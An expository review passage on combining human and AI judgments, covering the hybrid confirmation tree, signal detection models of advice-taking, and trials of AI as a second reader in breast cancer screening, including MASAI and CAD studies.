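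The method also depends on knowing how confident each source is. On the noisiest photographs, mixed pairs were right 75% of the time when the model used both sources' confidence and corrected for their habitual labelling mistakes, and 64% of the time when it did neither.

In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to language models with a simpler weighted regression. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models picked the real summary of a study over a version with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate, yet adding a person improved every team of one, two or three models. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings, adding a person no longer helped reliably. They deliberately chose models that were not far ahead of the experts, and they warn that people may have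 nothing to add to a far better AI.

People can also know answers that a language model misses altogether. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, language models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. When a model failed, individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis 30% to 38% of the time.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

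These methods, like the algorithms that learn when to defer to a person, must be trained on cases with known answers. Berger and colleagues tested a simpler rule that needs no training, called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case independently, and if they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides the case without seeing the AI's answer.

The tree's result is always the majority view of the AI and two people, so it differs from the AI's answer only when both people independently reject that answer.

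If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, only the first person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with that person. In the third, only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the terms are 56%, 9.8% and 16.8%, for a total of 82.6%.

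It follows from the formula that the tree beats a single person whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Beating the AI is harder and requires

a < p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

The right-hand side is the chance that two people are right when they agree. If each is 70% accurate, that chance is 84.5%, so an AI more accurate than that should decide alone if accuracy is all that matters.

When the AI is an advisor instead, a person who disagrees with it must choose between the two answers. Let h be the chance that the person adopts the AI's answer when it is right, and f the chance when it is wrong. Accuracy is then

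pa + p(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − p)ah

This is the signal detection model of advice-taking, with correct advice as the signal, h as the hit rate and f as the false-alarm rate. The tree has the same formula, except that p, the tie-breaker's chance of being right, replaces both h and 1 − f. An independent tie-breaker therefore acts like an advice-taker with a neutral criterion and a d′ of 2z(p). A neutral advice-taker needs a d′ of 1.05 at telling right advice from wrong to match a tie-breaker who is right 70% of the time, and 2.35 to match one who is right 88% of the time.

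### Ten data sets

Berger and colleagues compared the two arrangements on ten data sets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and fake reviews, judging news headlines and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. In each data set, people had judged cases both with and without AI advice. The researchers took the unaided judgements, formed every pair of a first person and a tie-breaker, and worked out what decision the tree would have produced.

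The tree was more accurate than AI as advisor in all ten data sets, by between 0.3 and 6.7 percentage points. The pooled gain, which gives larger data sets more weight, was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Over half of the cases came from the rearrest study, where the gain was 5.8 points. The unweighted average of the ten gains is 3.4 points. For beer reviews, and for colonoscopies read by less experienced doctors, the gain could easily be zero.

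A second person had to break the tie in 20% to 49% of cases, so the tree uses more labour than one person working with an AI. Its accuracy also depends on who the second person is. For people in the bottom third of unaided accuracy, a tree with a tie-breaker from the top third was 17 points more accurate than AI advice. For people in the top third, a tree with a tie-breaker from the bottom third was 2.9 points less accurate than AI advice.

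Four of the data sets also included people who received explanations from the AI, in 16 different forms. The tree did better than these people in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about as well in two and worse in three. But three of those 11 are weak tests of advice, because people saw only an explanation, such as highlighted words, and not the AI's answer, which the tree used.

All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tie-breaker with 51% accuracy is barely better than chance. People who saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy beat the tree by six points, but copying the AI would have been better still.

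### A difference in threshold

The tree could do better because tie-breakers are better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, or because they side with the AI more often. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations when applied only to disputes, meaning cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | Adopts the AI's answer when it is right | Rejects the AI's answer when it is wrong | d′ | c |
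|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI advice | 34% | 80% | 0.43 | +0.63 |
| Tie-breaker in the tree | 71% | 47% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

People who receive advice and tie-breakers are almost equally good at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, but their thresholds differ. People who receive advice usually keep their own answer. Tie-breakers have no earlier answer to defend and don't know what the AI said, and they agree with it more often than not.

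Berger and colleagues conclude that people with advice discriminate poorly and rely too little on the AI. The pooled figures suggest that low reliance explains most of the gap between the two arrangements. If people with advice kept their d′ of 0.43 but had the tie-breakers' criterion, they would adopt 70% of right answers and reject 46% of wrong ones. That would almost match the tree's performance without needing a second person. Getting people to shift their criterion that far may be difficult, but the hotel-review result suggests that telling them how accurate the AI is can help.

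The low d′ explains why neither arrangement improves much on the AI alone. The human and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13.

| How disputes end | Right AI answers adopted (of 21) | Wrong AI answers rejected (of 13) | Disputes settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person always wins | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| AI as advisor | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
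| Hybrid confirmation tree | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI always wins | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Using the tree settles no more disputes correctly than always following the AI. Even with the best possible threshold, a person with a d′ of 0.43 would settle only about 21.5 disputes correctly. To be clearly more accurate than its AI, a team needs people who are better at recognising the AI's errors.

The signal detection model correctly predicted which arrangement would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. The researchers estimated h and f from the same data, so this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. It does show that the model's assumption of independent errors, though not quite true, rarely makes it predict the wrong arrangement.

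### When the AI is wrong

People often justify human oversight by the need to catch an AI's mistakes, but when the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than AI as advisor. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right, and in those cases the tree was 10.4 points more accurate.

The tree's weakness comes from requiring two people to reject a wrong answer. Tie-breakers were right in 71% of disputes when the AI was right and in 47% when it was wrong. These rates would be equal if errors were independent, so people tended to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

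Whether the tree is better than advice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The tree accepts 7.8 more right AI answers in every 100 cases than advice does, but also 4.3 more wrong ones. Advice is therefore better if accepting a wrong AI answer is more than 1.8 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The same calculation for each pair of rows in the table gives a ranking.

| Cost of accepting a wrong AI answer, if rejecting a right one costs 1 | Best of the four |
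|---|---|
| Below 1 | The AI always wins |
| 1 to 1.8 | Hybrid confirmation tree |
| 1.8 to 2.7 | AI as advisor |
| Above 2.7 | The person always wins |

The tree's range is narrow, and the table leaves out the cost of the second person. The boundaries are also approximate. Calculating from the 10.4-point gain and the 11.9-point loss puts the boundary between the tree and advice at 2.4 instead of 1.8, probably because the two sets of figures average over cases differently.

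The AI's accuracy matters just as much. The next table varies that accuracy, assuming that the 10.4-point gain and 11.9-point loss stay the same. The AIs in the ten data sets were right about 73% of the time if every case is weighted equally, and 77% if every data set is weighted equally.

| AI's accuracy | Tree's accuracy minus that of AI as advisor | Advice is better if accepting a wrong answer costs more than |
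|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.7 points | 0.9 |
| 73% | +4.4 points | 2.4 |
| 90% | +8.2 points | 7.9 |
| 99% | +10.2 points | 87 |

The tree is more accurate on average if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. With a very accurate AI, advice is better only if the AI's rare errors are extremely harmful, as they might be if it were approving dangerous instructions. The assumption behind the table is strong, because a better AI may make fewer but subtler errors, and people may reject even fewer of those.

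These drawbacks concern checking the AI, but when judging cases, a hospital would care more about how often the arrangement misses cancers or raises false alarms. The tree had a higher hit rate than AI as advisor in all ten data sets, but a lower false-alarm rate in only half of them. A clinic that mainly fears missed cancers might therefore prefer the tree, even though it lets more of the AI's errors through. An organisation that needs people as a safeguard against a faulty or compromised AI has more reason to worry about the 47%.

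### Correlated errors

In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when errors are correlated. They measured the overlap with Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two reviewers are right and wrong together only as often as chance would predict from their accuracies, and 1 if they are always right and wrong together. For two equally accurate reviewers, κ equals the error correlation, φ.

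Their model treats the first person as an opinion leader. The AI and the second person each copy the leader's answer on a random share of cases and answer independently on the rest. The copying is a modelling device that lets the researchers set κ to whatever value they want to study. The table applies their formulas to people who are right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time.

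| κ between person and AI | κ between two people | Tree | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 87.6% | 86.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 84.7% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 83.4% | 82.4% |

The tree beats the AI by six points when errors are independent, but does worse than the AI when κ is 0.5 throughout. The third row shows that overlap between the two people's errors can make the tree worse than the AI even if the AI's errors are fairly distinct, because a tie-breaker who thinks like the first person tends to repeat that person's mistakes.

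Berger and colleagues then tested the tree on six data sets, covering skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and forecasts of world events. It beat a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat majority votes of 15 people. In five of the six data sets, people's answers overlapped more with each other's than with the machine's, which helps explain why replacing one of three people with a machine worked. But in every data set the machine alone was more accurate than the tree. The tree would therefore help an organisation that already pays several people to judge each case, but it would reduce accuracy where the machine could decide alone.

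An organisation can adjust the tree to how serious each kind of error is by changing the AI's threshold for flagging. If the AI flags everything, the tree becomes the either-flags rule for two people, since a flag from one of them is enough. If the AI flags nothing, it becomes the both-flag rule. Settings in between give a range of hit rates and false-alarm rates, and in each of the six data sets at least one setting had a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate than the three-person majority. A company worried about missing harmful outputs could therefore keep the tree and lower the AI's threshold.

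### From simulated pairs to real ones

The researchers assembled the pairs afterwards from people who thought they were judging alone, so no one in these data sets worked in a tree. In a real tree, the first reviewer would know that someone else might settle the case, and could put in less effort. The tie-breaker would know that the case was in dispute, and might guess what the AI had answered.

The tests of advice were also somewhat artificial. In several data sets, people answered before they saw the AI's answer, which probably made them more reluctant to change their own. People who see the AI's answer first may defer to it more, which would bring their threshold closer to the tie-breakers' and shrink the tree's advantage.

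The researchers also chose to count the AI's unsure answers as wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, so this choice put its accuracy at 52%. In practice, a tree could send a case to a second person when the AI is unsure.

Bad cases made up half of the deepfake, headline and hotel-review sets and half of one skin-cancer set. In screening or content review, they may make up 1% or less. If the first person and the AI are each right on 90% of good cases and 90% of bad ones, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of each kind. Bad cases are then as rare among the cases they disagree on as among all cases, so tie-breakers would face the same pressure towards a strict threshold as the first reviewers. Studies of arbitration in breast screening test this more directly, because cancers there are rare.

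Most of the AI systems were also much weaker than current ones. They included a word-counting classifier, a statistical model with a few inputs and image networks of a mid-2010s type. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 95%, the formula for independent errors gives the tree an accuracy of only 89%. Two people who agreed to overrule such an AI would be wrong more than three quarters of the time.

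## Retrospective studies of AI as second reader in breast screening

In most of Europe, two trained readers examine every woman's screening mammograms, a practice called double reading. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If the readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group decides. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.

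Researchers can test an AI on a screening programme's records by replacing the second reader's answers with the AI's. The records contain two human readings of each case and, after a few years, show who turned out to have cancer. Cancers are rare. Screening in England found 9.0 per 1,000 women in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

### What arbitration adds to double reading

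The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) note that recalling every woman whom either reader flags necessarily lowers specificity. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) used a year of records on 805,206 women in England to measure the effect of arbitration. First readers flagged 4.76% of the women, and at least one reader flagged 6.19%. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08%. They recalled fewer women and found more cancers than first readers alone would have, because only the second reader had flagged 627 of the 7,055 cancers.

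Without arbitration, there would have been about 17 false alarms for each of those 627 cancers. This ratio varies between programmes. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 screenings, second readers found 82 more cancers and raised 530 more false alarms, or between six and seven false alarms per cancer.

The two human readings are less independent than they look. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England. The software hid the first reader's decision from the second for only 34% of them. When the first reader had flagged a woman, the second disagreed 39% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33% if it was visible. In Scotland, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*,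 found that second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. At centres that arbitrate only disagreements, a second reader who goes along with a false alarm sends a healthy woman for further tests without arbitration.

An AI that isn't given the first reader's decision can't copy it. If such an AI does better than a human second reader, some of the advantage may come from this independence, which a centre could also get by hiding the first reader's decision from the human second reader.

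### Replacing the second reader in 50,000 cases

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with real arbitrators, reported in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They selected 25,000 women from each of two London centres, most of them screened in 2016, and ran a Google AI on their mammograms. They excluded about 9% of cases, mostly because the AI could not process them, which left 45,602 women. The human arm kept both original readings, and the AI arm replaced the second reading with the AI's.

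Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases afresh. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case that either reader had flagged. In the AI arm, the pairs saw the first reader's opinion and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas.

The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 39 months, and 723 women met this definition. The original screening had found 352 of the cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings, and 235 were next-round cancers, found at the following screening about three years later. An AI could add most by flagging the interval and next-round cancers, because the original screening had cleared all of these women.

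The table gives the published rates and the d′ and c calculated from them. "Before arbitration" means that a flag from either reader counts.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, before arbitration | 55.7% | 8.7% | 1.50 | 0.61 |
| Two people, after arbitration | 48.0% | 3.5% | 1.76 | 0.93 |
| Person and AI, before arbitration | 65.4% | 11.8% | 1.58 | 0.39 |
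| Person and AI, after arbitration | 49.2% | 3.2% | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The hit rates look low because they include cancers that nobody found at the time, some of which may not have been visible. After arbitration, the AI arm's hit rate was 1.2 points higher than the human arm's (95% interval −0.7 to 3.2). Warren and colleagues conclude that the AI arm was no worse than the human arm, within a margin of five percentage points set in advance. That margin is reasonable for the hit rate but very generous for false alarms, since it would have allowed a rise from 3.5% to 8.5%. The false-alarm rate was slightly lower with the AI, so the margin did no harm here.

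The two centres show that a protocol can shift readers' thresholds. Before arbitration, the human pairs flagged 6.4% of healthy women at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 11.2% at the centre that arbitrated every flagged case. Readers who know that someone will check every flag can flag more freely. After arbitration, the rates were 3.6% and 3.4%.

### The detections that arbitration removed

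Arbitration removed most of the AI's extra detections. Before arbitration, the person and the AI together flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two people. Afterwards, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. For next-round cancers, the share flagged fell from 34.0% to 8.1% for the person and the AI, and from 12.8% to 5.5% for two people.

A simulation without arbitrators would not have shown that most of the AI's gain in cancer detection disappeared after arbitration. In a companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI on mammograms from 115,973 women at five services, including the two that Warren and colleagues used. They compared the readings before arbitration and calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise cancer detection by 18%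 to 20%. Warren and colleagues found a similar difference before arbitration, with 473 cancers in the AI arm and 403 in the human arm, or 17% more. After arbitration, the counts were 356 and 347, a difference of less than 3%.

The next table follows the AI arm's flags through arbitration. The counts come from the published percentages.

| | Flagged before arbitration | Still recalled afterwards | Share kept |
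|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 349 | 325 | 93% |
| Interval cancers | 44 | 12 | 27% |
| Next-round cancers | 80 | 19 | 24% |
| Women without cancer | about 5,300 | about 1,440 | 27% |

Arbitration kept almost all the cancers that the original screening had found, but it kept flagged interval and next-round cancers no more often than false alarms. On these cases, the arbitrators did about as well as they would have by choosing at random. The human arm looks similar. It kept 41% of such cancers and 40% of false alarms, although it started with only 51 of these cancers.

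The final human step can discard what the AI adds and still improve the overall figures. It removed 73% of the false alarms but only 25% of the hits, because people could recognise most of the flagged cancers. This raised the AI arm's overall d′ from 1.58 to 1.83.

However, the rise in d′ is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. When d′ is calculated separately for each type of cancer, it fell in the AI arm, from about 3.6 to 3.3 for cancers found at the original screening, from 0.73 to 0.50 for interval cancers and from 0.77 to 0.45 for next-round cancers. The overall d′ rose because the formula assumes that the impressions left by cancers form a single bell curve, whereas here about half the cancers were fairly obvious and the other half nearly invisible. Raising the threshold loses many of the nearly invisible cancers but hardly any of the obvious ones, which increases the calculated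 d′ even if detection has not improved. If the false-alarm rate had fallen to 3.2% with d′ unchanged for every type of cancer, the overall hit rate would have been 53.5% and the overall d′ 1.94.

The centres could not have made that change with only two yes-or-no readings, which don't record how suspicious each mammogram looked, as a stricter threshold requires. A more useful way to judge arbitration is to compare the unnecessary recalls it prevented with the cancers it dismissed. In the AI arm, it spared about 3,860 healthy women a recall and dismissed 117 flagged cancers, or about 33 unnecessary recalls prevented for each cancer dismissed. A programme that considers a missed cancer more than 33 times as bad as an unnecessary recall might prefer to skip arbitration. But it would then recall 13% of all women instead of 4%, and further tests might not have found every flagged cancer.

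### Why arbitrators overruled the AI

The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 lost cancers, and only the first reader had flagged the other 24. The original screening had found 13 of the 93, while 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. For 84 of the 93, experts who took no part in the arbitration had recorded where the cancer was, so Warren and colleagues could check the AI's boxes against those locations.

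| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other places | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In 36 of the 84 cases, arbitrators who saw nothing wrong in the area the AI had boxed were probably right. The AI's flag counted as a hit only because the woman had a cancer elsewhere. Some such hits are bound to occur, since the AI also flagged about 7% of healthy women. On its own, the AI flagged 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of the next-round cancers, but it marked the right place in only 16% and 15%. Its advantage in finding cancers early is therefore considerably smaller than the whole-case figures suggest.

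In about half the cases, though, the AI had marked the cancer and the arbitrators still dismissed it. They may have seen no signs of cancer themselves. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had interval cancers, and saw signs of cancer in only 31% of the mammograms.

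Arbitrators also had reason to be strict because the base rate of cancer was low. The AI raised 3,124 false alarms, and arbitrators correctly overruled 2,307 of them. Excluding cancers found at the original screening, only about one in 30 of the women the AI flagged were later diagnosed with cancer. An arbitrator who knew these odds and could see nothing in the box would usually have been right to dismiss the AI's flag.

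Other evidence suggests that the arbitrators lacked information the AI could have given them, or had information it lacked. The AI scored every box, but the readers saw only the boxes that passed its threshold, without their scores, so they couldn't tell a strong suspicion from a marginal one. The AI did not use earlier mammograms, which can make a suspicious area less worrying by showing that it has not changed in three years. Earlier mammograms were available for three quarters of the 93 overruled cancers, compared with half of all cases arbitrated in the AI arm. After the study, 12 of the 21 readers who answered a survey called the AI unreliable when earlier mammograms existed. Only one of the 22 readers had used an AI before, and their training consisted of a ten-minute video, 100 example cases and a short pilot.

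Warren and colleagues propose showing the AI's confidence for each box, reducing the number of false boxes, letting the AI use earlier mammograms and telling readers how their past cases turned out. They also suggest sending women straight to further tests when the AI's confidence is very high. Better displays would help if arbitrators dismiss cancers they could have recognised. If people cannot see the cancers, only sending women straight to further tests would preserve the AI's detections, and the programme would have to act on flags that no person could check.

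### Fewer readings, more arbitrations

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings, or cut it by 46% after allowing for cases the AI could not process. It also raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other, where many of the extra cases would have gone to arbitration anyway.

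Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. Their reported counts give only about 34% on that assumption, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated for five services. Some centres let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitrations, so the time saved may be that of staff who cannot arbitrate. A centre that is short of arbitrators could raise the AI's threshold to reduce arbitrations, but the AI would then detect fewer cancers.

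### Second readers who know that the first was an AI

Arbitrators in the AI arm always knew which opinion was the AI's, so the study can't show whether they would have treated the same flag differently if it had come from a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the AI as first reader instead. Four radiologists each read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw boxes drawn by a first reader, either a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists, and then made the final decision. The researchers randomized both the type of first reader and whether the radiologists were told which type it was.

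| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 28.5% | 1.55 |
| Final decision with the AI first | 85.2% | 20.5% | 1.87 |
| First radiologist alone | 84.3% | 15.5% | 2.02 |
| Final decision with a radiologist first | 90.7% | 16.4% | 2.30 |

Final decisions were worse when the first reader was an AI, mainly because this AI raised many more false alarms than human first readers did. Second readers scrutinised the AI's readings more closely. Among first readings matched on whether they were correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI, mostly because second readers removed its false alarms. But second readers added only about 0.3 to d′ whether the first reader was the AI or a human, far too little to make up for the AI's lower starting d′.

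The scrutiny also led the second readers to dismiss 13 correct flags, all of them from the AI. They knew that the first reader was an AI in seven of these cases and did not know in the other six, so open distrust of AI is unlikely to be the main explanation. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, and false boxes elsewhere may have made the correct ones less convincing.

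Telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist raised the share of readings in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. Sossavi and colleagues attribute the rise to knowing that the first reader was an AI. But the reported test statistic fits a comparison that pools AI and human first readers, so knowing that the first reader was a radiologist may have had an effect too. The study is also small, and readers may behave differently when they find cancer in more than a third of women than when they find it in one in a hundred.

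### The ARIES study

A much larger study, known as ARIES, needed no new human decisions. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025) simulated two ways of using an AI on 306,839 past screenings from three British services. Many of the researchers worked for the AI's developers. In one simulation, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader. In the other, it did so only when both would not recall the woman. In all other cases, the simulation used the original second reader's decision and, where needed, the original arbitration.

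The first arrangement, which resembles the hybrid confirmation tree, reduced the workload by 42.5%. Recalls fell from 4.4% to 4.1% of women, and cancer detection fell from 8.1 to 8.0 per 1,000. The second arrangement reduced the workload by 39.6%, with almost the same effect on recalls and detection. The results were similar across age groups, breast densities and ethnic groups, a comparison that smaller studies can rarely make.

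The small fall in detection is partly a result of the study's design. If the first reader cleared a woman and the AI flagged her, the simulation checked the original second reader's decision. If that reader had also cleared her, she was not recalled, even if she later turned out to have cancer. The simulation could therefore show that the AI saves work with little loss in detection, but it could hardly show the AI finding a cancer that both readers had missed.

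Oberije and colleagues estimated what the AI might add by counting the interval cancers it flagged, which were 41.2% of the total. Extrapolating from two other centres, they predict that an AI used as an extra reader would find 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women. This looks optimistic, because the study had only 1.2 interval cancers per 1,000 women in total, and the AI flagged about 0.5 per 1,000. Most of the predicted gain would have to come from cancers that weren't in the interval cancer records, such as those found at the next screening. People would also have to accept the AI's flags, and the arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' study upheld the AI's flag for only 27% of the interval cancers it had flagged.

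### What the records leave out

In all these archives, the outcome depended partly on the original human decision. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* describes this problem, known as verification bias. Women recalled by radiologists had further tests that could reveal a cancer, but women flagged only by the AI did not.

Suppose that a person and an AI each catch 80 of 100 cancers and that their errors are independent, so they both catch 64. If the records include only the cancers that the person caught, the person appears to have caught all 80 and the AI only 64 of them. The AI's other 16 correct flags count as false alarms. Warren and colleagues' data show some of this effect, because the two original readers had, by definition, flagged all the cancers found at the original screening.

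Following women for 39 months reduces the bias, because many missed cancers are diagnosed in that time. But it adds uncertainty in the other direction, because a cancer found three years later may have been too small to see at the original screening, or may not have existed yet. Flagging that woman would then count as a hit and clearing her would count as a miss, even though there was no visible cancer to find. Records also can't show whether recalling her would have led to an earlier diagnosis, or whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped her.

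The first readers whose decisions were archived also worked with human colleagues. Their thresholds might shift if they knew that an AI would read every case after them, but a simulation that reuses their old decisions holds those thresholds fixed. The arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' study did make new decisions, but they knew that no patient's care depended on them.

An AI threshold set on old images may also not suit new ones. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran their AI silently at two services, using thresholds set on mammograms from around 2016. It flagged 11% to 12% of women, well above their target, and they had to make the thresholds stricter.

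*Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* describes a randomised trial as the gold standard for comparing an AI with human readers, but impractical for every product and every new version. Researchers can use archived screening images to check a new version's hit rate and false-alarm rate much faster. However, archives are least reliable for the cancers that only the AI flags, which are the cases where it would add value as a different kind of reader.

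## Trials and working programmes in breast screening

Archived images cannot show how radiologists react to software whose output affects a real patient. American clinics have used computer-aided detection (CAD) with real patients for many years. This older software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, after promising results on selected test cases. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying more for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms for women in the programme.

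### Prompts that moved the threshold

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD. Thirty-one of the mammograms came from women who later had interval cancers. Researchers examined records of clinical practice at 43 American facilities, seven of which started using CAD between 1998 and 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compares digital mammograms read between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it. The table gives the published rates and the d′ and c calculated from them.

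| | CAD | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 19 radiologists | No | 32.2% | 16.9% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| | Yes | 42.1% | 23.9% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Seven facilities, 1998–2002 | No | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| | Yes | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| 271 radiologists, 2003–2009 | No | 87.3% | 8.6% | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| | Yes | 85.3% | 8.4% | 2.43 | 0.16 |

In the test and at the seven facilities, hits and false alarms rose together, c fell and d′ hardly changed. The radiologists could have achieved the same without any software by recalling women more readily. At the seven facilities, the change led to roughly 160 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer found, and the rise in the hit rate may have been due to chance. The facilities had only 156 cancer cases after they adopted CAD, so the d′ with CAD could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 2.4. The result for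 CAD was worse in a model that adjusted for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, where the area under the ROC curve was 0.87 with CAD and 0.92 without it. In a larger analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% after facilities adopted CAD, and the hit rate did not change.

By the period Lehman and colleagues studied, the shift towards leniency had disappeared, but CAD still brought no benefit. In their ROC model, which estimated threshold and accuracy separately, accuracy was lower with CAD. Among 107 radiologists who read both with and without it, the hit rate was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because these radiologists typically used CAD on more than nine in ten mammograms, and some read with it at one site and without it at another, so differences between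 sites may have contributed.

The number of false marks helps explain why CAD did not raise d′. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic view, CAD would find one extra cancer in 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists have to dismiss nearly every mark, and may dismiss the useful one too. Lehman and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which radiologists were less likely to flag a visible, uncalcified lesion if CAD had not marked it. CAD may therefore have lowered radiologists' threshold in some places and raised it in others.

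### The MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a newer AI, Transpara, which scores each examination for risk and marks suspicious areas on only the riskiest 30% or so. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and they analysed 105,915.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's 2023 interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists always saw the score. If the AI had marked the images, they read them first without the marks and then with them. They were to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was obviously false. In both arms of the trial, second readers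 could see the first reader's assessment, and readers could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, including interval cancers. The numbers of interval cancers below are calculated from the published rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.

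| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| d′ | 3.03 | 2.81 |
| c | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, while the numbers of consensus meetings and false alarms barely changed. Specificity was 98.5% in both arms. A lower threshold could explain the early CAD results, but it would not produce these. If double readers with a d′ of 2.81 had lowered their threshold enough to reach a hit rate of 80.5%, their false-alarm rate would have risen to about 2.6%, adding more than 500 false alarms. This conclusion does not depend on the assumptions behind d′, because a higher hit rate at the same false-alarm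 rate lies on a higher ROC curve whatever the shape of the underlying distributions.

The threshold was in the same place in both arms relative to healthy women, about 2.17 standard deviations above their average, so the lower c in the AI arm does not indicate leniency. It was lower because cancers were easier to tell apart from healthy tissue, which moved the midpoint between the two curves. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), similarly concluded that the AI helps to discriminate and does not just amplify suspicion. The difference in d′ is 0.22, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.42, so the size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction.

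### Which cancers count

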